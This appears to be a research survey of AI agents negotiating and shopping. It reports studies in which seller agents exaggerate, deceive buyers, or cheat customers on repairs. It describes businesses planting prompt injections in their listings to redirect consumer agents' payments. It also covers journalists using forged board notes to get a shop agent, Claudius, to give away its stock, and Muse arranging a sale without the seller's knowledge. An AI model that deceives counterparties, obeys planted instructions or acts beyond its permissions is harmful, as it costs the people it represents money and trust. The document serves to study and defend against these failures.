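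The evidence is more mixed for sellers that only receive an instruction. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents wrote descriptions of real data services for other agents to choose from. Their instructions were to get chosen more often and didn't mention rivals or honesty. Sellers running on four of the five models exaggerated only mildly, mostly by adding features that their services did provide, but they left in claims that their own records contradicted. Those on the fifth model exaggerated severely. A business could therefore give two vendor agents the same instruction and get mild exaggeration from one and severe exaggeration from the other.

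Agents sometimes justify deception by pointing to their instructions. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents asked about their conduct admitted deceiving the other side and said it was necessary to maximise profit or win the negotiation. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may not be accurate, but these agents had at least recognised that they were deceiving the other side.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no detectable increase in misleading messages from agents whose revenue was falling, but the margin of error was wide. Their odds of sending a misleading message could have been anywhere from about 0.25 to 2.5 times those of other agents.

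### A market with 300 businesses

Most of these tests pair one buyer with one seller, so the buyer can't leave a dishonest seller for another one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 consumer agents and 300 business agents. The businesses were fictional restaurants and contractors. Consumer agents could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay.

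Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain, or utility, was:

utility = value × fit − price

A customer's gain is fit times value, minus the price paid. Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items, so a meal that costs $20 on average is worth $40 to the customer. If the customer asked for outdoor seating, buying the meal for $18 gives a gain of $22 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and a loss of $18 at one without. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' gains.

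When each consumer agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower with an ordinary search that matched words on menus, but the main commercial models still did better than a shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and never asked about amenities.

In this market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut consumer welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Theory suggests that a traveller gains from asking more hotels, but most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them and did no better.

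One likely reason is that agents rarely wait to compare proposals. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%, a smaller advantage of 4.5-fold. A hotel could exploit this without lying, by replying within a second and charging more.

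The "over quality" part of that claim is less certain than the ratio. The only set-up described for the bias tests used three identical businesses. If their proposals were also identical, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. The test shows that agents don't wait, but not how much better a later offer would have to be for them to choose it. The welfare losses are better evidence of harm, because the businesses in that comparison did differ.

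An agent's place in the search results mattered much less. The leading models chose each of the three positions about equally often, but the small Qwen3-4B chose the third-listed business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

### Fake awards and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Three versions of the text used tactics familiar from marketing to people: invented credentials, invented popularity, and frightening claims about competitors. Two others used prompt injection. One told consumer agents to choose the business, and the other presented its instruction as an emergency that ruled out the competitors.

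| Consumer agent's model | Marketing tactics | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the emergency version |
| GPT-4o | Raised payments to the manipulator | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Raised payments, especially credentials and popularity | Often redirected all payments |
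| Qwen3-4B | Raised payments, especially credentials and popularity | Often redirected all payments |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, seldom paid manipulators, but only because it seldom managed to pay anyone.

The differences between models are large enough to matter to a shopper. GPT-4o was a popular commercial model, and a single planted instruction could send all its customers' money to one restaurant. The MIT entry Inject+Voss also used planted instructions to extract opponents' limits. All the models in the table are at least a year old, and newer ones may resist more. But the descriptions in the experiment were fixed and fairly crude, and a real seller could keep rewriting its text until consumer agents responded.

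Resisting a fake award is also easier than telling it from a real one. In this market a customer's gain depended only on items, amenities and price, so an agent lost nothing by ignoring every award and review. But a traveller cares whether a hotel is clean and well run, so her agent can't ignore claims about these things, and it may be unable to check them from the hotel's own description.

### Repairs the buyer can't judge

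A traveller whose rental car breaks down may not know whether it needs a major or minor repair, but the garage does. Economists call such services credence goods because the customer has to trust the seller about what is needed. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated this kind of market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with GPT-5.1 on both sides.

Four sellers competed for four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a large or a small problem, and only the sellers could tell which. A large repair cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a small repair cost 2 and fixed only a small one. A successful repair was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed out of the market kept 1.6. Each seller posted a price for each type of repair.

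A seller could undertreat by doing a small repair on a large problem, overtreat by doing a large repair on a small one, or overcharge by doing a small repair and billing for a large one. Erlei and Meub gave some sellers a goal and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on people. The table covers markets that ran for 16 rounds with no rule against cheating. In the columns marked "known", customers could recognise a seller they had used before.

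| Sellers | Undertreatment, sellers unknown | Undertreatment, sellers known | Customer's gain, sellers unknown | Customer's gain, sellers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | almost 100% | 87% | 1.61 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 5.55 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.1, maximise combined payoff | 6% | 3% | 6.23 | 6.42 |

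With no stated goal, GPT-5.1 nearly always cheated customers who had large problems. When customers could not recognise sellers, it also overcharged 62% of the time, compared with 99% for sellers told to maximise their own payoff and 79% for people. But the prompt for all these sellers included a reminder that they had no legal obligation to solve the problem. This may have encouraged cheating, and an ordinary vendor agent would not usually get such a reminder.

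A one-sentence instruction about fairness nearly eliminated undertreatment, but it left sellers with about zero profit when customers could not recognise them, and sellers told to maximise the combined payoff lost money. A garage would therefore have little reason to give its agent either instruction unless required to.

The customers' agents made cheating easier by looking mainly for low prices. Suppose a small repair costs a garage 2 and a large one costs it 6. A garage that charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to misdiagnose. A garage that charges 3 and 4 earns 1 on a small repair but loses 2 on a large one, so it will always recommend the small one, even when the car needs the large one. An agent looking for low prices will choose the second garage.

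Erlei and Meub tested a rule that let customers verify which repair they had received, so that a seller could no longer bill for a large repair after doing a small one. The rule raised the share of possible gains that the market achieved from 13% to 34% when people took part and could not recognise sellers. With GPT-5.1 sellers that had no stated goal, the share fell from 47% to 9%, because the sellers kept doing small repairs when customers needed large ones.

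Making sellers liable for fixing the problem worked better. In single-round markets, every customer took part under liability. Without any rule, customers avoided all sellers except those told to maximise the combined payoff. Liable sellers still overcharged when they could, but the repair got done, so overcharging only moved money from customer to seller.

### Would repeat business keep sellers honest?

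A hotel that hopes a guest will return has a reason not to cheat her, but one-off experiments leave this out. The repair-market experiments tested it by making sellers recognisable to customers. Sellers with no stated goal became somewhat more honest, and their customers did better. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff still undertreated every time. Their customers did worse than when sellers were anonymous, and would have been better off staying out of the market.

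Each customer's agent had a record of its purchases and what it had gained from them, so it could tell that a repair had failed and who had done it. It went back anyway if the price was low enough. The prospect of repeat business can deter sellers from cheating only if buyers stop returning to those who cheat them, and these agents mostly kept returning. A consumer agent with a simple rule for dropping such sellers might do better.

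*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) gives the objection more support. In its simulated online market, sellers had reputations and faced higher platform fees, a price war or heavy debts. Dishonest sales made up only about 3% to 4% of profit under each pressure. Adding warrants, a form of guarantee, nearly eliminated deception except when the pressure directly reduced sellers' margins.

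In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues found that agents with better reputation ratings took a smaller share of the surplus. A typical difference in ratings was associated with a loss of about 1.8 percentage points, roughly equal to the gain associated with a typical difference in lying. A hotel would need some repeat business to make up for that loss, and a hotel beside an airport may get very little.

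Concern for reputation also deters only conduct that customers notice. A traveller will notice an unexpected $40 resort fee, and her complaint may lead others to book elsewhere. But if the hotel's agent falsely says that $190 is the minimum when the hotel would accept $150, she will never learn of the lie. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests users' agents against scripted opponents that deceive and plant instructions, concludes that reaching an agreement does not show that an agent represented its user faithfully.

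Real markets have protections that many of these experiments omit. The repair markets had no public reviews, so a cheated customer could not warn others, and neither the repair markets nor *Magentic Marketplace* offered refunds. A company that supplies consumer agents to a million people could also compare their bookings and spot a dishonest hotel much sooner than any one guest could. But a hotel chain could also try thousands of descriptions and sales pitches on the same consumer agent and keep those that brought in the most money.

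## What has been observed in real commerce

By late 2026, millions of people had an agent that could shop for them. Some of these agents haggle, but it is rarely clear from public reports whether the seller was also using software to bargain. The best-documented commercial use of negotiating agents is still business purchasing, where a large company's agent bargains with a supplier's staff.

### Agents that can buy

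When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, it said that Muse could negotiate for its users, sell a car for more and lower a bill (Meta, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up a Muse agent in the first month and a half, according to company figures in NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). Meta says they use it mostly for shopping, but we can't tell from that how many have had it bargain.

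NPR describes one user, Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston. Lindsey had bought two shirts for about $70, and Muse found from his email that the shop had since put them on sale. The shop refused to match the sale price. Muse then suggested wording to request a one-time exception, and Lindsey got $54.11 back. He also had Muse phone to cancel one subscription and bargain down another, which saved him about $500 a year in total.

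Muse spotted the opportunity for a refund and supplied the words, but Lindsey made the request himself. He told NPR that he could have done it without AI but would never have thought of it. The phone call about the second subscription is a real case of a consumer agent haggling, but NPR doesn't say whether a person or a program answered. The $500 also includes savings from the cancelled subscription, which didn't get him a better price.

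Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Muse has also bargained on a seller's behalf. It negotiated with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, agreed on a price, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup. The seller didn't realise that anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, and Meta was investigating. In its launch statement, Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before sensitive actions. Its examples are sending an email and making a purchase, and they don't include agreeing to a sale.

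OpenAI has concentrated on payment. In November 2026 it gave its agents, called Dots, a digital wallet, starting with US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the wallet as a way to complete purchases, not to lower their price, though a user could presumably have a Dot email a seller to ask for a discount. OpenAI expects users to later approve purchases in advance, within spending limits. Such a limit would be a budget, not a reservation price, and some agents in the simulated purchases overpaid when they had a large budget.

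According to EMARKETER, Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can automatically buy an item once its price falls to a target the customer has chosen. This isn't bargaining, because nobody answers the target with a counter-offer. But Amazon does receive a figure that may be close to the customer's reservation price. EMARKETER doesn't report that Amazon uses these targets to set prices, and a customer would have trouble finding out whether it does.

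How a company earns money from its agent may also affect how hard the agent bargains. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). If the cut were 3% of the price, talking a hotel down from $200 to $160 would cost Meta $1.20, while losing the $200 booking would cost it $6. Meta would then have more reason to complete the booking than to lower the price.

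In *AI is bringing haggling back to holiday shopping*, the economist Allison Schrager (2026) accepts that an agent may not act in its user's interests, but points out that the user can switch to a competitor. Switching protects only people who can tell they got a poor deal, and participants in Project Deal gave little sign of noticing.

### Which shops let agents in

A consumer agent can't bargain with a seller that refuses to deal with it. By the autumn of 2026, large sellers had adopted very different policies toward consumer agents.

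| Company | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them |
| eBay | Restricts them from completing purchases |
| United Airlines | Restricts them on its own site and through travel agencies |
| Tapestry (owner of Coach) | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout |
| Walmart | Sells inside Google's Gemini, where its own agent takes over the basket |
| QVC | Lets them complete purchases |
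| Shopify | Welcomed Muse |

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes the policies of QVC, Tapestry and Walmart, and Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* describes eBay's. PYMNTS also reports that about 60% of people's most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website, so by refusing outside agents, Amazon closes off a large part of the market they might otherwise serve.

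*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse altogether. When Meta declined, Amazon blocked the agent. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without identifying itself. Meta says that Muse uses stored passwords without being able to see them. Both claims about the passwords could be true, since Meta would still hold them even if Muse couldn't see them.

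Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and sponsored listings have little influence on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects retailers like Amazon to protect their access to human shoppers, whom they can also persuade to buy extras. Amazon cited privacy and harm to its advertising business when it won a court order against the AI company Perplexity, according to Parisi (2026). The Information reports, however, that Amazon runs its own agent, which buys from other retailers' sites for Amazon customers.

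Some of the sellers' worries are practical. The RealReal, a luxury resale site, lets shoppers reserve an item for 20 minutes. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes a test by The Verge in which Muse kept renewing reservations on ten one-of-a-kind items for hours without buying any. Those reservations gave the buyer ten free outside options and kept everyone else from buying the items. If a traveller's agent held rooms at ten hotels while it haggled, she would be in a strong position, but nine of the hotels would have turned guests away without getting a booking from her. Hotels would probably respond by charging for holds or refusing them.

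### Have two agents met over an ordinary purchase?

None of these reports clearly describes a consumer agent haggling with a vendor agent. The nearest case is Walmart's arrangement with Google, in which Gemini helps the shopper choose and Walmart's agent, Sparky, handles the basket. PYMNTS describes this as a way for Walmart to keep its relationship with the customer and mentions no negotiation over price. In Project Deal, agents represented both buyers and sellers of real goods, but it was an experiment among colleagues.

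Yossi Levi, who founded the car-trade outlet Car Dealership Guy, expects AI agents for car buyers and dealers to negotiate with each other by 2029, according to Cerca News' *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026).

Simpler forms of automated selling are much older. On eBay, for example, sellers can set prices at which the site automatically accepts or rejects offers. An agent that made offers there would be bargaining with a very basic vendor agent. Phone companies and hotels may also have software that grants discounts to customers who complain or threaten to leave. They have little reason to publicise how large a discount it will give, so agents could be bargaining with each other more than public reports suggest.

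### Walmart's agent and its suppliers

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan. The fullest published account, *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2022), describes Walmart's early trial with Pactum. Walmart had too many suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with each one, so many smaller suppliers had received standard terms. In the trial, Pactum's software negotiated by chat with 89 suppliers in Canada.

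Walmart reached a deal with about 64% of the suppliers, compared with a target of 20%. It saved an average of 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After it expanded the system to other countries, it reached a deal with 68% of suppliers and saved an average of 3%.

These figures are a poor guide to what a consumer agent could save. Walmart had the only agent, and it chose the suppliers, the issues and the limits. The other side was a person whose firm might badly need Walmart's business. A traveller bargaining with a hotel chain is usually the smaller party, so the chain's position is more like Walmart's. The account also measures success mainly from Walmart's side, and Walmart employees helped write it. A supplier that waits longer for payment is in effect lending Walmart money, and the savings figure leaves out what that costs the supplier.

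The trial shows how automation can bring bargaining to deals that used to have standard terms. A 1.5% saving on a $10,000 contract is $150, which may not cover a professional buyer's time but easily covers the cost of a chat with software. The futurologist Magnus Lindkvist expects agents to change trade between businesses more than retail, according to Business Leader's *Agentic commerce*, which reports on his talk at a Mastercard event. This seems plausible, since businesses already negotiate many of their prices.

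### Shops that customers talked into giving things away

A vendor agent can be the weaker side when customers can say anything to it. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude-based agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent ordered tungsten cubes, made up business details and said it would appear in person.

Anthropic then moved the experiment to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists could message the agent, Claudius. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they twice got it to cut every price to zero. They first persuaded it to embrace its supposed communist roots, and later showed it forged board meeting notes that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away, and it ended more than $1,000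 in debt.

The journalists didn't need to be good at haggling because they changed what the agent treated as its job and whom it treated as in charge, much as Inject+Voss did to its opponents in the MIT competition. But they were trying to break the system and risked nothing, whereas a customer who forged company records to get free goods from an ordinary shop would be committing fraud.

Anthropic reported that its office shop improved somewhat after the company gave Claudius better tools, made it check costs before quoting a price, and added an AI manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A second language model is therefore an unreliable safeguard if the same kind of pleading works on both, and a minimum price enforced by the checkout software would be more reliable.

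A hotel chain could protect every booking by adding a minimum price once, so vendor agents may not stay this easy to exploit. But a $120 minimum would not stop the chain's agent from accepting $125 from a traveller who would have paid $200.

### What success stories leave out

Lindsey's phone company or streaming service might have offered the same discount to anyone who called. Measuring what Muse added would require giving the agent to a random half of a group of customers and comparing their bills with the other half's. None of the cases above includes such a comparison. The Walmart figures, for example, don't show what a human buyer would have achieved with the same suppliers.

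Companies also choose which results to publish. Meta's chief AI officer said that Muse could save a user $1,000, but the tester in TechRadar's *I challenged Meta's Muse AI to find me $1,000* saved $35. One test can't refute the claim, since some users may well save that much, but it does show that such a claim is a poor guide to what the typical user saves.

Failed attempts are especially easy to miss. Suppose an agent asks for a lower price on 20 bills and gets $100 off each of two. The average saving is $10 a bill, but someone who read a news story about only the two successes might think it was $100. A full record would also include the time spent and any deals lost because the agent pushed too hard.

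The security company DataDome, cited by NPR, found that agents' traffic to retailers grew 47% on Black Friday, compared with 28% for human shoppers. Those growth rates don't show what share of visits came from agents, and an agent may check a price many times without buying anything.

### Will posted prices survive?

Schrager recounts that shops adopted fixed prices because they were simpler and more transparent than haggling and felt fair. Agents remove much of the inconvenience of haggling, but people are still just as annoyed at paying more than someone else. Schrager notes that when the burger chain Wendy's tried to charge more at busy times, customers hated it.

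That annoyance can lose the seller later sales. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment on customers who had recently bought an item that the company later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the drop was largest among the company's best customers. A hotel that gives one guest's agent a room for $150 could lose later bookings from a regular guest who paid $220 and finds out. Agents that compare prices across many users would make this more likely.

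A seller can also charge people different prices without haggling, by estimating what each customer will pay and showing each one a different fixed price. Xie cites another experiment in which personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. They cut customers' total gains by 23%, even though more than 60% of customers paid less, because a few people can lose more than the rest save. If three guests each pay $150 and the hotel changes their prices to $140, $140 and $190, two of them save $10 each but the group pays $20 more.

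Comparison shopping may be a better defence against such pricing than bargaining. Schrager argues that if one seller charges a customer more because of an expensive postcode, an agent can find another that charges less. When shopping first moved online, comparison sites made prices more uniform across sellers, and agents could do the same without bargaining. This fits the theory that adding a bidder often helps more than negotiating better. But Schrager expects competing agents to push up the prices of scarce goods.

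Haggling seems most likely to increase where prices are already negotiable or where asking for an exception often works, as with used goods, cars, subscriptions, refunds and supply contracts. Software makes it worthwhile to negotiate over sums that few people would spend an hour on, as Walmart found with its smaller suppliers. An increase is less likely for a standard hotel room on an ordinary night, because the hotel can hold to its price and refuse to deal with agents that haggle.

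Posted prices could also survive mainly as opening offers. Lindsey's shop had a fixed price and a rule against matching its later sale, but it still gave him money back when he asked a second time. If many sellers behave this way, a hotel might keep listing a room at $220 and quietly accept $180 from any agent that presses for a discount. Schrager finds the idea of battling agents creepy and is glad that people like her can opt out and go to a store, but in such a market they would pay the full price.

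## Technical rules proposed for agents and marketplaces

Muse arranged a sale that the seller didn't know about, and Claudius gave away its stock. Ordinary software around the language model might have prevented both mistakes. Researchers and companies have proposed such safeguards for agents, along with rules for the marketplaces where they trade. These proposals are much better at preventing a disastrous purchase than at getting the buyer a good price.

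### A $200 limit in code

A check outside the language model can enforce a price limit that a prompt can't guarantee. The model submits each offer or acceptance as data, and a short program blocks any price above the limit, even if a vendor agent has persuaded the model to agree to it.

The table applies a $200 limit to the traveller from the earlier examples, who values the room at $200 and free cancellation at another $30.

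| Deal the model wants to make | Traveller's gain | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Room only, $210 | −$10 | Blocked |
| Room only, $195 | $5 | Allowed |
| Room only, $150 | $50 | Allowed |
| Room only, $190 plus a $40 resort fee | −$30 | Blocked only if the program checks the total |
| Room with free cancellation, $210 | $20 | Blocked |

The check prevents overspending, but it allows both $150 and $195, and at $195 the hotel gets $75 of the $80 surplus. It also blocks the last deal, which would have left her better off. The program could instead compare the price with the value of the whole package, but she would then have to tell it what each extra is worth to her.

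A budget check is less reliable when the agent has to estimate the cost. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), which is about planning rather than bargaining, reports that language-model agents with a budget rule still produced plans that exceeded the budget in 15–30% of cases. The overruns were small, and a check missed them when it used the same data the agent had tuned its plan on. Testing the plans on fresh data removed the overruns but also most of the plans. The same problem could arise for a trip whose cost depends on taxi fares and exchange rates.

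Enforcement code can also have bugs. *Concordat* (2026) describes a framework that tracks what agents spend. An early version didn't stop agents that had exhausted their dollar budgets. It also accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $200 could have given a helper −$50 and ended up with $250. The next version fixed both errors. When one agent gives another an allowance, the framework deducts it from the first agent's budget. This prevents the two from spending the same money twice, as some Kasbah visitors' agents did. But splitting $200 into five allowances of $40 doesn't help a traveller who wants only one of five rooms. She needs a rule that lets only one agent commit at a time.

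### Doing better than $195

A consumer's agent needs a target price as well as a limit to get a better deal. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) describes a planner, separate from the language model, that sets how many sellers to approach and the most to pay any of them. Suppose hotels' costs are spread evenly between $100 and $200, and each hotel accepts any price above its cost. With a cap of $150, the agent has a 50% chance of getting a room if it approaches one hotel and an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) if it approaches three. With only one hotel, it would need a cap of $187.50 to have the same chance. Approaching more hotels therefore lets the planner set a lower cap, although each extra negotiation has a cost.

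The planner's cap is only as good as the planner's estimate of what sellers will accept. The design also includes a program that checks every action before it goes out, but the study covers only the planner, so it doesn't show how well the checks work.

Code could instead set every price and leave the model to write the messages, as it did for the opponents in *TERMS-Bench*. Zhang and colleagues told the model to state each price exactly, without rounding. Setting prices in code gives full control over them, but a crude formula could cost the traveller more than it saves. In that benchmark, a simple concession rule did much worse than the best language models.

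Requiring the model to bargain more deliberately has been less successful. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents state what they wanted in return for a concession before each offer. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Agents given information about the other side's preferences understood it but didn't reliably use it to their advantage, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome. A program that sets a good opening bid might therefore help more than a rule about how the model should reason.

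### Hiding the budget

Telling an agent to keep information secret only slightly reduces leaks. In *MAGPIE* (2025), some negotiating agents received a list of facts they must not disclose and a warning of penalties, while others had to judge what was sensitive. The list and warning reduced the share of private information that leaked by 4.1 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

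A safer design never gives the negotiating model the traveller's $200 limit, so the hotel's agent can't trick the model into revealing it. A separate program sets the next price the model may offer, such as $150, and decides whether the model may accept the hotel's reply. But if the program always allows $199 and refuses $201, a hotel can still find the limit by trying enough prices. The model may also bargain less well over a package without access to the limit.

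The pattern of offers can also give a limit away. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) uses the example of Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health insurance premium and has a private budget of $3,000. Cryptography can stop the insurer from reading the budget, but the insurer may still infer it from her agent's offers. The proposed remedy is to randomise the offers enough to satisfy a standard called differential privacy. For any two nearby budgets A and B, and any set of possible offer sequences:

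P(offers | budget A) ≤ e^ε × P(offers | budget B) + δ

When ε and δ are small, the offers look much the same under either budget. Suppose a hotel thinks a buyer's limit is equally likely to be $190 or $200. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, seeing the offers can raise its confidence in either limit to at most 52.5%. Protection is weaker for budgets further apart. If "nearby" means within $10, the hotel could become up to 62% confident when the two possibilities are $150 and $200.

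In tests, randomised offers cut an opponent's accuracy in inferring the budget by 43–50%, and 90.4% of negotiations succeeded. But the method disadvantages buyers who want the seller to know their limit. A traveller who really can't pay more than $130, for example, will find it harder to convince the hotel of that if her offers are randomised.

### Keeping the hotel's text separate from instructions

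Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the other party's messages as text. One defence is to have a separate component, which cannot pay or make offers, turn the hotel's message into fixed fields such as price, fees and checkout time. The negotiating model receives only those fields, so a planted instruction to reveal the traveller's limit never reaches it.

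*When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* reports that a parser (a language model combined with other code) read requests almost perfectly, without inventing values. Text written to deceive the parser would be a harder test. Fixed fields also discard useful remarks that don't fit them, such as a warning that the pool is closed. A hotel can still enter a false statement in a valid field.

A second language model that checks for manipulation is a weaker safeguard. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) warns that a judge built from the same model as the agent it checks shares that agent's blind spots. For example, if a message must contain an exact phrase, a model may paraphrase it, while a text-matching rule will detect that the phrase is missing. Claudius's lenient AI manager had a similar weakness.

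The designers of AP2, a payment protocol for shopping agents that Google introduced in 2025, assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells developers to treat every language model as a potential attacker and to limit the damage with other checks.

### Asking the user, and walking away

A consumer agent could ask for approval before it makes a binding deal. In *Concordat*, the model can request approval, but only a function supplied by the application can grant it. AP2 requires the approval screen to run on ordinary code, which prevents a language model from misdescribing the purchase. If Muse had needed such approval for sales, the seller would have known that a buyer was coming.

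A traveller who is in a meeting when an approval request arrives may lose the hotel room, and someone who gets ten requests a day may stop reading them. Asking only about the final deal reduces both problems, and it avoids the constant overruling that seems to have hurt players in the chip-trading experiment. But the traveller may still approve a poor price, because a screen that shows $195 next to the $220 list price makes the deal look good. The screen should also show what other hotels quoted.

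A rule for when to walk away addresses a different failure, in which weak buyer agents kept asking for discounts until the rounds ran out. The traveller's software could end the talks at half past five, or after three rounds without a concession, and book the nearby hotel at $170. The planner in *Parallelism or Concession?* can also cancel a purchase before contacting anyone.

*Constitutional Gating* tested stopping rules in a small study in which agents tried to arrange meetings. In every version of the experiment, fixed rules cut failing conversations short, at the fourth turn in one scenario and the third message in another. Adding a recovery step turned all five deadlocks into meetings. Five cases are too few to establish a success rate, but a recovery step could be useful in shopping. Code that proposed the midpoint price before leaving might save deals like those in *AgenticPay* that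 failed over a few dollars, though a hotel that expected this offer would have a reason to hold out for it.

### Rules for everyone in the market

A marketplace operator can change the protocol for everyone, which no single agent's safeguards can do. Zlotkin and Rosenschein argued that a good protocol should give no company a reason to switch its agent to a more exploitative strategy. For each of five proposals, the table compares findings from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, with related results from language models.

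| Marketplace rule | Support from theory | Related results from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Structured, binding offers | Most bargaining models assume them | Agents limited to numbers reached slightly fewer deals |
| Waiting period | Sealed-bid auctions need a common closing time | Agents usually took the first proposal |
| Sealed offers or a mediator | Some versions make honesty each side's best policy | Agents often misled each other in a sealed-price game that allowed messages |
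| Verified claims | Penalties can remove the gain from lies that others can check | Letting customers verify repairs backfired, while guarantees reduced deception |
| Reputation | Repeat business can deter cheating if buyers leave cheats | Customers' agents kept returning to cheats |

A marketplace can require structured offers and still let agents chat. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues let agents talk freely but gave them separate actions for formally proposing an order and for paying. If a marketplace made those proposals binding and required them to state the full total, a hotel couldn't promise $160 in chat and add a $40 fee later. Banning conversation entirely may favour one side. When Liang and Xu removed conversation, the split between buyers and sellers shifted towards buyers with OpenAI's two smaller models and towards sellers with Google's two larger ones.

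With a waiting period, the marketplace would hold all replies for a set time, such as a minute, and then release them together. Suppose five hotels' quotes are spread evenly between $100 and $200, and fast hotels are no cheaper than slow ones. The first quote to arrive averages $150, while the lowest of the five averages about $117. Waiting would save the traveller about $33 on average if her agent compares the quotes. The delay matters little on an ordinary night, but in a nearly full town she might lose the last room.

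Sealed offers also require hotels to trust that the platform collecting them won't show their bids to rivals. Cryptography can prevent this by having each hotel first submit a code computed from its price and a long random number, then reveal both after bidding closes. Nobody can read the price from the code beforehand, and anyone can check afterwards that the hotel didn't change it. The platform could still ignore a bid. In the auction described earlier, the traveller pays the second-lowest bid, so a platform that earned a commission on the price could gain by leaving that bid out.

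A mediator needs even more trust, because it learns both sides' limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to mediators, so even an honest one can't complete every worthwhile deal without a subsidy.

Users may overestimate what identity checks prove. The Universal Commerce Protocol is a shopping standard that Google developed with retailers and technology companies. Its draft specification ties the name of each feature a business offers to a web domain. This proves who controls the name, but according to the specification it doesn't prove that the owner is trustworthy, so a dishonest hotel can pass the check under its own name.

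UCP's *Discount Extension* handles some claims about customers sensibly. An agent can claim that its user has a store card, and the shop can show a provisional discount, then verify the claim when the purchase is completed. A hotel could treat loyalty membership the same way. An agent can't use this method to verify a hotel's claim that $190 is its minimum price, because the minimum depends on private information about the hotel's costs.

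### What the payment and commerce protocols cover

AP2 covers payment authorisation using mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed one authorises a particular deal.

| Mandate | What the open version can record | What the closed version records | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | The merchant's signed order, including items and price | The merchant |
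| Payment | A price range, permitted payees and payment dates | The exact amount, payee and payment method | The payment provider, card network and merchant's payment processor |

If the traveller is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. Otherwise she signs open mandates in advance, and her agent later signs closed ones that must meet her conditions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the hotel and the payment companies to check the mandates with ordinary code. The agent can't use the same open mandate for another purchase until it receives a signed rejection of the first, so a traveller who wants one of five rooms doesn't pay for several.

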